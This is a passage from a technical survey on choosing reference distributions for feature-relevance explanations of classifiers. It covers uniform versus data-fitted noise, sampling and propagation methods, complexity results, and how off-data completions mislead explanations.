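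In the extreme case, a value never varies in the data. The corner pixels of MNIST images are black in every training image, so a Gaussian fitted to each pixel has zero variance there and always replaces black with black. A corner pixel in an ordinary digit therefore can't be relevant in any explanation made with that distribution, even if turning it white would change the classifier's answer. Uniform noise would reveal this sensitivity, which matters when testing the model for hidden sensitivities but not when asking why this digit differs from other digits.

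### Choices to make before drawing

Pixels have a natural range, but an analyst can easily apply it at the wrong stage. Many image classifiers first subtract the training mean from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation. For MNIST, this changes the range from [0, 1] to about [−0.42, 2.82]. If the analyst then samples uniformly between 0 and 1, the samples cover only original brightnesses from 0.13 to 0.44.

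Features such as income have no natural upper limit. If the analyst uses the highest value in the file as the limit and one applicant earns 10 million, 99% of uniform draws will exceed 100,000. That single record then determines almost every completion. The analyst can avoid this by setting the range from knowledge of the subject, but has to state that range as an assumption.

For a truncated Gaussian, the analyst must also choose μ and σ. Setting μ anywhere other than the midpoint of the range makes values near one end more likely to be drawn than values near the other, which may be sensible but is a further assumption. The smaller σ is, the more the choice of μ matters, because sampling gets closer to replacing every value with the constant μ.

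Independence between features follows from the maximum-entropy rule, because their joint entropy is at most the sum of their separate entropies and equals that sum only if they are independent. Any correlation therefore adds information. However, some features, such as body mass index, weight and height, are linked by definition, and drawing them separately gives contradictory inputs. If they belong to one group that is kept or removed as a whole, the analyst can draw height and weight and calculate the index from them.

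For a categorical feature, a uniform distribution gives each category the same probability. A truncated Gaussian makes sense only if the categories have an order. Many models encode a category as a row of zeros with a single 1. The analyst should draw the category first and then encode it, because flipping a separate coin for each of four such columns gives a valid row only a quarter of the time. The distribution also depends on the list of categories. If the categories are "employed" and "unemployed", half of the draws are employed. Splitting "employed" into full-time, part-time and self-employed raises that share to three quarters.

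Text raises the same problem on a larger scale. Language models process tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The closest equivalent of uniform noise is drawing every token with equal probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, "the" then appears on average once in 50,000 draws, although it makes up about one in twenty words of ordinary English. Most replacements are rare words and fragments. Models with different vocabularies also receive different noise, even for the same sentence. Adding continuous noise to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model avoids drawing from the vocabulary, but the resulting vectors generally don't correspond to any token.

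### Noise fitted to the image being explained

*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) takes an intermediate approach, CartoonX, which applies RDE to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A wavelet transform represents an image as a coarse version plus details at several scales, from broad shapes to fine texture, and an inverse transform restores the pixels. A small set of these coefficients can describe smooth areas with sharp edges, so the explanation looks like a simplified drawing instead of scattered dots.

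Their recipe, which they call Gaussian adaptive noise, begins by dividing the coefficients into groups. For each group Aᵢ they compute the mean and standard deviation of the image's own coefficients h:

μᵢ = mean of h over Aᵢ, σᵢ² = mean of (h − μᵢ)² over Aᵢ.

They then draw replacement values for that group from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, combine these with the kept coefficients, and transform the result back into an image. CartoonX uses one group per scale. The pixel version of RDE puts all pixels in a single group.

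Grouping the coefficients by scale is necessary because, in most photographs, those for fine detail are close to zero, while those for coarse structure are large. A single distribution for both would either cover the image in strong fine texture or hardly change its coarse shapes.

Kolek and colleagues chose this noise over an inpainting model because they wanted a simple, well-understood distribution, and accepted that it would not represent the data accurately. The noise needs no dataset, but its parameters come from the image to be explained, including the removed part, so the replacement values still carry some information about what they replace. For example, a dark photograph gets dark noise. Each image therefore has its own reference distribution, which makes distortions hard to compare across images. A normal distribution also has no limits, so the completed image can contain values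 outside the allowed range unless the analyst cuts them off.

### Uniform in one unit is not uniform in another

The maximum-entropy distribution depends on how the feature is measured. Let b be a pixel's brightness, between 0 and 1, and let s = b² be another measure of it. If b is uniform, s has density 1/(2√s), which is highest near zero, and half of the draws have s below 0.25, or equivalently b below 0.5. If s is uniform instead, b has density 2b and mean 2/3, and only a quarter of the draws have b below 0.5.

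Explanations change depending on whether b or s is uniform. Suppose a classifier with this pixel as its only input outputs 1 when b is above 0.5, and the input has b = 0.8. With b uniform, the Shapley value of the pixel is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and dropping the pixel gives an expected distortion of 0.25. With s uniform, the average score is 0.75, so the Shapley value falls to 0.25 and the distortion to 0.125. At a tolerance of 0.15, RDE would keep the pixel if b is uniform but drop it if s is uniform.

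A reference distribution that is uniform on one scale may not be uniform on another. For example, image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, where the amount of light is roughly the stored value raised to the power 2.2, so uniform noise in the stored values is not uniform in light. The choice of scale also matters for amounts of money. If amounts between 1,000 and 100,000 are drawn uniformly, half are above 50,500, but if their logarithms are drawn uniformly, half are above 10,000.

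Multiplying pixel values by a constant does not distort uniform noise, so a scale from 0 to 255 gives the same noise as a scale from 0 to 1. Only nonlinear changes of scale, such as squaring the brightness, distort the distribution. Drawing values from a dataset avoids this problem, because squaring a brightness before drawing it gives the same result as squaring it afterwards. Jaynes later addressed the problem by measuring continuous entropy relative to a base measure, but the analyst then has to choose the base measure instead.

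Kolek and colleagues illustrate a related effect with a hypothetical classifier of points in a plane. They describe each point by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, then by its angle and distance from the centre, using uniform noise in both cases. Keeping the angle gives a low distortion, but keeping either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate does not. They conclude that angle and distance suit this classifier better. But the noise changes along with the features. Uniform distances up to 1 put half of the points within 0.5 of the centre, which is only a quarter of the disc's area. Anyone comparing explanations in two representations therefore has to consider both changes.

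### Noise in many dimensions

The second limit on uninformativeness comes from the number of features. A single uniform pixel can have any brightness, but the average of many such pixels hardly varies. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the average is 0.5 with a standard deviation of

0.289/√784 = 0.289/28 ≈ 0.01.

About 95% of noise images therefore have an average brightness between 0.48 and 0.52. The handwritten digits average 0.13, about 36 of these standard deviations lower. Average brightness varies even less under a truncated Gaussian with σ = 0.25, where its standard deviation is 0.008. Other summary statistics of the uniform noise are just as predictable. For example, with 256 brightness levels, a noise image contains about three completely black pixels, while around 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black.

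For a model that responds to overall brightness, replacing pixels with uniform noise is almost the same as replacing them with a fixed grey of 0.5. Suppose a classifier answers 1 if the average brightness is above 0.3, and the input is a digit with an average of 0.13, so the answer is 0. Replacing every pixel with uniform noise almost always changes the answer to 1. To keep the answer at 0, the kept set must contain at least about 40% of the pixels, even if they are all black. If the threshold is 0.6 instead, full noise almost always gives 0, so the smallest kept set is empty. Both classifiers use only brightness, but their explanations are very different because the noise's average of 0.5 lies above one threshold and below the other.

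The analyst could instead draw one brightness at random and give it to every removed pixel. Each pixel is then still uniform on its own, and when every pixel is removed, the average is uniform too, but the image has no texture. No distribution avoids this trade-off, because pixels that are each uniform can only have a uniform average if they are all equal. The analyst therefore has to decide which aspects of the input the noise should leave undetermined.

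Very specific noise may also be unlike anything the model was trained on. *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* (2020) objects that it is unclear whether an image is still in the classifier's domain after part of it has been replaced with random noise or a background colour. A change in the score may then show only that training did not determine the model's behaviour on such inputs.

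### Where the advice comes from

People drew replacement values uniformly long before anyone argued for it in this setting. The 2010 version of IME used uniform draws, as did some tests of explanations. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) describes two tests that replaced the supposedly relevant pixels and checked whether the model lost confidence. One replaced each pixel with its opposite and the other with a uniform random number, leaving it unclear which substitute was more appropriate.

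The first theoretical work on RDE also used uniform noise without defending it. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) assumed independent uniform distributions for all variables, which turns probabilities into counts. The published experiments instead used Gaussians that Macdonald and colleagues fitted to the training images. In the version with a covariance, they approximated the covariance by a matrix of rank 30, so the noise varies in only 30 directions, although even the small MNIST images have 784 pixels. Its entropy is therefore minus infinity, which makes this distribution far from uninformative.

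An explicit warning against fitting the reference distribution closely to data seems to date from 2020. *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* (Macdonald, 2020), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, mainly proves that small relevant sets are hard to find. A year later, Macdonald and colleagues cited this paper, along with Janzing and colleagues, for the claim that more data-adapted distributions "can even be detrimental" to uncovering a classifier's reasoning. Janzing and colleagues support only part of this claim, since their own formula draws replacement values from the data.

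The full argument appears in the journal version of the 2019 complexity paper, which Wäldchen and colleagues submitted in August 2020 and published in January 2021. This version adds a short section on the choice of distribution, with an example of a boat classifier that actually recognises water, on which the ship example above is based. Wäldchen and colleagues write that data-adapted distributions may obscure how a classifier reasons, and they recommend a distribution that is "oblivious to the correlation between boats and water". Uniform noise meets this requirement, but so does drawing each feature separately from the data. The argument therefore rules out noise that preserves correlations, but the case for uniform noise in particular must rest on the other reasons, such as transparency and the treatment of common values.

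Practice did not change immediately. In their 2021 experiments, Macdonald and colleagues justified using a Gaussian by citing the danger of adapting too closely to the data, but they still estimated it from the training set.

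## Computing relevance under the chosen distribution

An expected distortion or a Shapley value is an average over completions, and an image has far too many completions to run each one through the model. Even if each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 completions. An analyst can estimate the average from random draws or approximate it with formulas that track how the noise passes through the network. Finding the smallest kept set is a separate and much harder problem.

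### Sampling

The simplest method is to draw n completions, run the model on each and average the results. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. For scores between 0 and 1, the average of n independent draws misses the true mean by t or more with probability at most

2 exp(−2nt²).

With t = 0.05, this probability falls to 5% when n reaches ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738. About 740 draws therefore estimate v(S), the mean score for a kept set S, to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of features or the reference distribution, so 740 draws are enough for eight bits or a photograph with 150,000 values, whichever distribution they are drawn from.

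Halving the error takes four times as many draws. An error of 0.01 requires about 18,400. The number of draws needed per kept set grows slowly as more sets are checked. For 1,000 kept sets chosen in advance, 2,120 draws each are enough to get all of them within 0.05 at once.

Distortions need more precise estimates than scores because the tolerances are small. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier changes its answer in 2% of completions, which is a distortion of 0.01. With 740 draws, about 15 will show a change, and the estimated distortion will usually be within 0.005 of the true one. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,400 draws for the same accuracy because it allows for the largest possible spread of outcomes.

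Often the analyst only needs to know whether a kept set preserves the answer with probability at least some threshold δ. Wäldchen and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that 2 ln(3)/γ² draws are enough to distinguish such a set from one whose probability is below δ − γ. The test is wrong at most one time in three, and repeating it and taking the majority verdict reduces the error rate. For γ = 0.1, one test takes 220 draws.

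In 2019, Macdonald and colleagues decided against sampling in their search, arguing that it might be infeasible for some dimensions and distributions. The number of draws per kept set does not grow with the dimension, but a search may evaluate thousands of kept sets and run the network hundreds of times for each.

### Propagating means and variances

Their alternative, assumed density filtering, passes a mean and a variance, rather than individual completions, from layer to layer. The networks alternate linear steps with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

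A linear step with weights W and biases b turns a mean μ and covariance Σ into

mean: Wμ + b, covariance: WΣWᵀ.

These rules are exact for any distribution. For the ReLU, the method assumes that its input z is normally distributed. With η = μ/σ, and with g and G again the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function, the output has

mean: σ g(η) + μ G(η),

mean square: μσ g(η) + (μ² + σ²) G(η),

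and its variance is the mean square minus the squared mean. The method then treats this output as if it were normal too and continues with the next layer. The mean and variance of the final score give the expected distortion, which depends on nothing else.

Suppose a neuron computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and applies a ReLU. The analyst keeps x₂ at 0.5 and draws x₁ uniformly between 0 and 1. Then z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 × 1/12 = 1/3, so σ is 0.577. The rules give an output mean of 0.577 × 0.399 = 0.230 and a variance of 0.167 − 0.053 = 0.114. But z is uniform between −1 and 1, so the true mean is 0.25 and the true variance is 0.104.

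The error nearly vanishes when many removed features feed the neuron. With 100 uniform inputs, half with weight 0.2 and half with weight −0.2, z again has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3, but it is almost exactly normal by the central limit theorem. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, mention this theorem and maximum entropy as loose justifications for the Gaussian assumption. But a maximum-entropy guess need not be accurate. After the ReLU in this example, half of the outputs are exactly zero, so their distribution is not Gaussian.

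The method uses only the mean and covariance of the reference distribution and ignores its shape. Uniform noise therefore gives the same result as an untruncated normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.289, even though 8% of the normal distribution's values fall outside the allowed range. For a truncated Gaussian, the analyst has to enter the variance after truncation, not σ².

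Correlations between neurons cause further errors. Suppose z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/3, one neuron outputs ReLU(z), and another outputs ReLU(−z). A neuron in the next layer that subtracts the second output from the first recovers z, so its variance is 0.333. The simpler version of the 2019 method keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so it treats the two outputs as uncorrelated and gives a variance of 0.227. The other version approximates the covariance of neurons i and j after the ReLU by G(ηᵢ)G(ηⱼ)Σᵢⱼ. This gives the correct variance for the difference between the outputs, but gives zero for the variance of their sum, which is actually 0.121.

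Macdonald and colleagues needed an approximation because, in 2019, researchers thought this covariance had no closed form. Wright and colleagues later expressed it as an infinite series whose first term is the 2019 approximation. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, found a closed form that uses only the normal density and the one- and two-dimensional normal distribution functions. They checked it against sampling on a network with 12 hidden neurons that estimates the condition of lithium-ion batteries. As the number of samples rose from a thousand to a million, the difference between the formula and the sampled estimate shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as it should if the formula is exact.

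This result covers networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs. It therefore applies to an untruncated Gaussian reference distribution but does not hold exactly for uniform or truncated noise. In deeper networks, the inputs to the second ReLU are no longer normal.

A cruder approximation replaces the network with a linear function around the mean input. For independent noise that is uniform between −β and β, *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) gives the output variance as β²/3 times the squared length of the gradient, and estimates the mean output as the output at the mean input. For the neuron with one uniform input, this estimate is 0, while the true mean is 0.25. Noise that covers a feature's whole range will often cross kinks like this neuron's, so the approximation is better suited to small disturbances.

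### Why exact propagation fails in general

If a family of distributions were closed under ReLU layers, meaning that passing any member through a layer always produced another member, the analyst could propagate a distribution exactly by updating only its parameters. Normal, uniform and truncated normal distributions do not form such families. Macdonald and Wäldchen (2021) proved in *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions* that no practical family is closed in this way.

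Their theorem covers families with finitely many parameters, in which the distribution changes continuously with the parameters. If such a family is closed under every ReLU layer, at least one of three restrictions holds: each layer has only one neuron, every distribution in the family has finitely many possible values, or the parametrisation is not locally Lipschitz continuous, so a tiny change in a parameter can change the distribution disproportionately. In the second case, each distribution amounts to a list of samples. The third case relies on constructions like space-filling curves, which are unusable for computation.

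The proof uses ReLU layers to project a distribution onto a line and then bend the line into a chain of straight segments. If the original distribution has infinitely many possible values, the chain can have any number of segments, with lengths chosen freely. Describing a chain with more than n + 1 segments takes more than n independent numbers, which contradicts the family having only n parameters.

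The theorem rules out a single family that works for all weights, but an analyst can still compute the exact mean and variance for a particular network, as Thompson and McCrory do for one hidden layer. Macdonald and Wäldchen note, however, that assumed density filtering is not guaranteed to be accurate after several layers. Sampling has a known error, so an analyst can search with assumed density filtering, which is faster, and then check the final kept set with a few hundred samples.

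### The RDE algorithm

Even with a fast way to compute distortion, nobody can try all 2^784 kept sets of an MNIST image. Macdonald and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between keeping and removing a feature with a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. Each completed feature is then a blend of the original value and the noise:

yᵢ = sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ.

A score of 1 keeps the feature and a score of 0 removes it. The algorithm looks for the scores that minimise

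D(s) + λ Σ sᵢ,

where λ is the price of keeping a feature. At λ = 0.5, raising one score by 0.1 is worthwhile only if it lowers the distortion by more than 0.05. The algorithm starts with every score at 0.2, computes D(s) by assumed density filtering, and repeatedly moves the scores in the direction that lowers the total fastest, resetting any that leave the range from 0 to 1. Because the problem is not convex, this can end at a solution that small changes cannot improve but that is not the best one.

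Intermediate scores are hard to interpret because the feature is neither kept nor fully removed. If a pixel has the value 0.8 and a score of 0.5, blending it with uniform noise gives values between 0.4 and 0.9, which still reveal that the pixel was bright. Analysts usually rank the features by score and treat the top ones as the kept set.

The price λ controls the size of the explanation only indirectly, so getting a set of about 100 pixels takes trial and error. In 2021, Macdonald and colleagues fixed the budget instead. They minimised D(s) subject to Σ sᵢ ≤ k, using the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 for optimisation under constraints. Each step has two parts:

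1. Compute the gradient of D, and form a mask v that gives a score of 1 to the k features whose increase would lower the distortion fastest and 0 to the rest. (If fewer than k features would lower it, only those get a 1.)
2. Move the current scores part of the way towards v, s ← s + η(v − s), where η is now a step size that shrinks over time.

For example, if there are four features, the budget is two and the gradient is (−3, −1, 0.5, −2), then v is (1, 0, 0, 1). Since s and v are both within the budget, every weighted average of them is too, so the algorithm never has to correct a step that breaks a constraint.

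A solution for one budget may be poor at another. A multi-rate version solves the problem for several budgets and averages the scores, so features chosen at many budgets rank highest. Another version optimises the ranking directly by minimising the average distortion over all set sizes. It needs a table with one row and one column per feature, which has about 615,000 entries for MNIST and 23 billion for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

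### The experiments of 2019 and 2021

The 2019 experiments used a small convolutional network that classified MNIST images with 99% accuracy and the larger VGG-16, which classified STL-10 colour photographs with 93.5% accuracy. The reference distribution was the fitted Gaussian, with either only variances or the rank-30 covariance. Macdonald and colleagues tuned the settings on a single image per dataset and compared both versions of RDE with seven other methods, including SHAP and LIME.

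Each test started from a completely random image and restored the original pixels in a method's order of relevance, recording how fast the distortion fell. The results are averages over 50 test images, five per class, with 512 noise samples per image for MNIST and 64 for STL-10. If the score lay between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error below 0.06 for a single MNIST image and 0.17 for a single STL-10 image, and averaging over images would reduce these errors. The inequality does not apply directly here because RDE explained the score before its conversion to a probability, and that score has no fixed range.

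On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest for the two RDE versions. For a handwritten six, both marked an area at the top that distinguishes it from a zero or an eight. On STL-10, RDE had the lowest distortion when only a few pixels were restored, but other methods sometimes did better as more were restored. The rank-30 version picked out finer details, such as parts of a dog's face. RDE had an advantage in this test because the test measures nearly the same quantity that RDE minimises.

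The 2021 study repeated the test with the same networks. On MNIST, each fixed-budget solution did well at its own budget and worse at others. The multi-rate version came close to the best of them at every size, and the direct ranking did best overall. On STL-10, the direct ranking was too large to compute. The multi-rate version combined 15 budgets from 2,000 to 50,000 of the 150,528 values and beat the original RDE at every size. Larger budgets mostly kept the features selected at smaller budgets and added new ones. A few Frank-Wolfe steps, which take seconds, were enough for accurate explanations.

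Both studies compare search methods under one fitted Gaussian, so their results give no evidence about which reference distribution is better.

### Hardness under the uniform distribution

None of these algorithms guarantees that the set of features it keeps is close to the smallest possible. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee this in the worst case, even under the simplest reference distribution, which replaces each removed feature with a fair coin flip. They proved this for classifiers built from logical operations, with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A ReLU network of moderate size can reproduce any such classifier, so the results extend to neural networks.

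The first result is that, for δ from ½ up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set with at most k features exists is complete for the class NP^PP, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. An NP problem involves deciding whether a solution exists that is easy to check once found. Here, even the check is hard, because it means deciding whether at least a share δ of up to 2^d completions preserves the answer. Questions about such shares belong to the class PP, and NP^PP combines the search for a solution with this kind of check.

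To prove this, Wäldchen and colleagues start from the NP^PP-complete problem of deciding whether the first k variables of a logical formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining ones make it true. An explanation can only keep a feature at its given value or randomise it, so they give each of the k variables two copies, one with the value 0 and the other with the value 1. Keeping a copy then stands for setting the variable to that copy's value. Whenever the copies disagree in a completion, an extra coin flip decides whether to reverse the classifier's answer. These cases therefore split evenly, and the majority depends only on completions in which the copies agree. Further additions to the formula shift the threshold from one half to δ and prevent the kept set from using other features.

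Sampling makes checking a set much easier, as long as the analyst accepts a gap γ between sets that pass and sets that fail. The second result is that finding a small set remains hard even with this gap. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α above zero. Keeping all d features already guarantees a factor of d, so a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee hardly any improvement on this trivial answer.

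The proof turns any logical formula into a classifier that has a small relevant set if some setting makes the formula true, and only very large ones otherwise:

- The classifier has q copies of each variable of the formula, and passes a 1 to the formula only if all q copies are 1. It answers yes if the formula is true or if every feature in a separate large block is 1. In the input to explain, all features are 1.
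- If some setting makes the formula true, the analyst keeps all copies of the variables that are 1 in that setting. Each other variable almost always becomes 0, because q coin flips rarely all come up 1. The formula therefore receives the right setting with high probability.
- If no setting makes it true, only the large block can produce a yes, and the analyst has to keep nearly all of it.

With 100 variables and δ = 0.95, eleven copies of each variable are enough. A removed variable then becomes 1 with probability 1/2,048, so the chance of any mistake is below 5%. The small set has at most 1,100 features, and the block can be far larger. An algorithm that reliably told the two cases apart would decide whether any given formula is satisfiable, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

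These are worst cases, and Wäldchen and colleagues point out that people regularly solve practical instances of problems that are hard in general. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gets around the hardness by settling for a weaker guarantee. For most inputs, its algorithm finds a set whose size is bounded in terms of the number of features needed on average to guarantee the classifier's answer, not the size of the smallest set for that input. The algorithm repeatedly adds the feature that makes the output most stable against noise, then checks the final set by sampling. But "most inputs" means most uniformly random inputs. For images, nearly all of these look like static, so the guarantee could hold even if the algorithm failed on every real photograph.

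Shapley values are easier to compute for some models. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a class of circuits that includes decision trees, provided the features are independent, as they are under uniform noise. For formulas that join several "and" conditions with "or", however, exact computation is intractable even under uniform noise. Under widely believed assumptions, it is also intractable to approximate the values to within a small percentage, or even to decide which of two features has the larger value. Sampling can still estimate a Shapley value to within 0.05, but that error is too large to be useful if the value is 0.001.

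### Keeping completions in distribution

Some analysts want to exclude off-data inputs from an explanation. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) considers the case where a second model, a detector, determines which completions count. It shows that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier this way is computationally at least as hard as explaining the detector. The proof uses a classifier that outputs a positive label only for the input being explained. Every other completion changes the output, so the only remaining task is to find which completions the detector accepts.

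Detectors are often more complex than the classifiers they accompany. The table compares explanations with and without a neural network as the detector. The decision diagrams generalise decision trees, and most researchers believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP.

| Task | Decision diagram | With detector | Linear classifier | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the answer | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
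| Smallest kept set that guarantees the answer | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of completions that change the answer | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

When the classifier is itself a neural network, adding such a detector doesn't change the complexity class, so the added complexity mainly affects simple models. The results concern strict guarantees over all accepted completions. Amir and colleagues say that δ-relevant sets and Shapley values, which depend on probabilities, need a separate analysis.

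### Independent, empirical and general distributions

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) analyze the search for relevant sets under three kinds of distribution: independent ones, such as uniform noise; empirical ones, which consist of the records in a dataset; and general ones, which can be anything. They find that assuming independence or using a finite dataset does not make it easy to find a relevant set that explains a single prediction.

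One cause is that keeping another feature can make the answer less stable. Suppose two features can each be 0, 1 or 2, and a classifier answers yes if both are 0 or neither is. The input is (0, 0), and the features not kept are drawn uniformly at random. Keeping both features preserves the answer with certainty, keeping one preserves it with probability one third, and keeping none preserves it with probability five ninths. If an algorithm starts with both features, removes one at a time and requires a probability of at least one half, it stops immediately because removing either feature lowers the probability to one third, even though the empty set meets the requirement.

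Finding a relevant set from which no feature can be dropped is NP-hard even for decision trees under uniform noise, a result Bassan and colleagues take from earlier work. They prove that the problem is also NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles under empirical distributions. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the smallest such set within any bounded factor, even if the dataset contains only one record.

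The problem becomes easier when the explanation covers the model as a whole. A global relevant set is a set of features that, when kept at each input's own values, preserves the model's answer with high probability on average over all inputs. Bassan and colleagues prove that, under any distribution, adding a feature never lowers this average, so removing features one at a time leads to a set from which nothing more can be dropped. This takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any model with an empirical distribution, where the analyst can go through the records one by one. If the features are also independent, a greedy search over a fixed dataset finds a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. A global set can help an auditor see which features a lending model relies on overall, but it does not explain why the model rejected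 a particular applicant.

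## How uninformative completions go wrong and how it shows

Even an exact calculation of relevance can mislead if the model's scores on the completions are meaningless. Training does not prepare the model to give sensible output for an image filled with uniform noise. This is the main objection to uninformative reference distributions, and it partly applies to every unconditional distribution.

### Four classifiers that agree on every real input

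In the earlier ship example, a few photographs showed a ship without water or water without a ship. Suppose now that none do: half the photographs show both and the other half show neither. Four classifiers use different rules. The first outputs 1 if there is a ship, the second if there is water, the third if there are both, and the fourth if there is at least one of the two. On this dataset, their outputs are identical. For a photograph that shows both, the explanations are:

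| Classifier | Output for a ship alone | Output for water alone | Uniform Shapley values (ship, water) | Conditional Shapley values (ship, water) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Water | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Ship and water | 0 | 0 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Ship or water | 1 | 1 | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.25 |

RDE also distinguishes the four classifiers under uniform completion. At a tolerance of 0.1, the smallest set of features to keep is the ship for the "ship" classifier, the water for "water", both features for "ship and water", and either feature alone for "ship or water". Under conditional completion, keeping either feature alone gives zero distortion for all four classifiers.

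To see where the differences come from, let a be a classifier's output for a ship alone and b its output for water alone. Each classifier outputs 1 for both features and 0 for neither. Uniform completion therefore gives a mean score of (1 + a + b)/4 with nothing kept, (1 + a)/2 with the ship kept and (1 + b)/2 with the water kept. The Shapley values are

φ(ship) = (3 + a − 3b)/8, φ(water) = (3 + b − 3a)/8.

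The four explanations differ only in their values of a and b, and no photograph in the dataset determines either value. Conditional completion never produces a ship alone or water alone, so its calculation does not use a or b.

One interpretation is that uniform noise reveals real differences between the models, which will matter when they are given an image of a ship in a dry dock.

On the other reading, the differences revealed by uniform noise never matter. If all future photographs resemble the dataset, the four classifiers will always agree, and which one a developer gets may be an accident of training. For a linear model with two identical inputs, the Lasso penalty is the same however the software divides a positive weight between them. The fitted model could use only the ship, only the water or any mixture, and the uniform Shapley values would depend on that arbitrary division. An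 Elastic Net favors equal weights. Apart from shrinkage, its output is then ½ for the ship alone or the water alone, and the uniform values are 0.25 each, the same as the conditional ones.

The choice between these readings depends on whether the missing combinations could occur in use. A ship in a dry dock is rare but possible, but hardly anyone will ever give a classifier an image of a bird surrounded by static. The first reading is therefore more convincing for a table with a few meaningful features than for pixels.

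Drawing replacement values from real records can still produce combinations that never occur in the data. If the analyst keeps the ship and takes the water value from a random photograph, half of the completions show a ship without water, as many as with uniform noise. Drawing whole records avoids such combinations only when the analyst keeps none of the original features. The resulting Shapley values still distinguish a model that detects "ship" from one that detects "water", but they are 0.25 for each feature whether the model detects "ship and water" or "ship or water".

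In images, almost every noisy completion is off-data, because real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used digits of 32 by 32 pixels that a generative model produced from ten numbers. Small changes that turn one such digit into another span 10 of 1,024 dimensions. Random noise moves a digit almost directly away from the data, because on average only about √(10/1,024) ≈ 0.1 of the noise's length lies in those 10 dimensions. This fraction fell to 0.012 when Bordt and colleagues enlarged the digits to 256 by 256 pixels.

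According to Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, an explanation depends on a model's off-data behaviour unless the analyst models the data distribution very precisely. This dependence lets people build models that behave normally on real inputs but whose explanations mislead when completions are off-data.

### Noise that makes everything look relevant

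If a score falls whenever noise enters an image, every region looks relevant. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the image classifier VGG19 gave the correct class a score of 0.44 for a photograph of a ptarmigan. Replacing part of the bird with Gaussian noise lowered the score to 0.19, but replacing part of the background lowered it further, to 0.16. An explanation based on these drops would rank the background above the bird. The noise came from Prediction Difference Analysis, which takes neighbouring pixels into account, so it was more data-adapted than uniform noise.

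Yi and colleagues then replaced the noise with patches from a neural network trained to continue the surrounding image. Changing the background now barely affected the score, and the explanation centred on the bird. They also deleted pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the score curve as the score fell, where a smaller area is better. The area was 0.002 with the network's patches and 0.007 with Gaussian noise.

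This comparison is suggestive, but it concerns one photograph, and the deletion test creates off-data inputs. The stable score also does not prove that the background was irrelevant. The network fills a gap in the background with more background of the same kind, so the score would stay stable even if the classifier relied on the background.

Off-data inputs can also push a model towards a particular wrong class. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of photographs from ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 classes. When half of each image was black, the convolutional network ResNet-50 often predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares more than the original object. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. By the time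 a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little relation to the original.

The explanations also became less reliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours and compared the most relevant patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours, which agreed barely more than random lists would. They then removed the patches ranked highest in each of four explanations: the network's own, one from a separately trained network of the same design, one from a network of a different design, and a random one. The predictions changed at roughly the same rate in all four cases, so the test could not distinguish the network's own explanation from a random one.

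The main experiments used black patches instead of noise, but Jain and colleagues report similar conclusions for other replacements. They avoided the problem with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some left out. Its predictions stayed much more stable, and the test now ranked its own explanation clearly above the other three. This needs no reference distribution, but it works only for models that accept incomplete inputs.

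### What retraining tests showed

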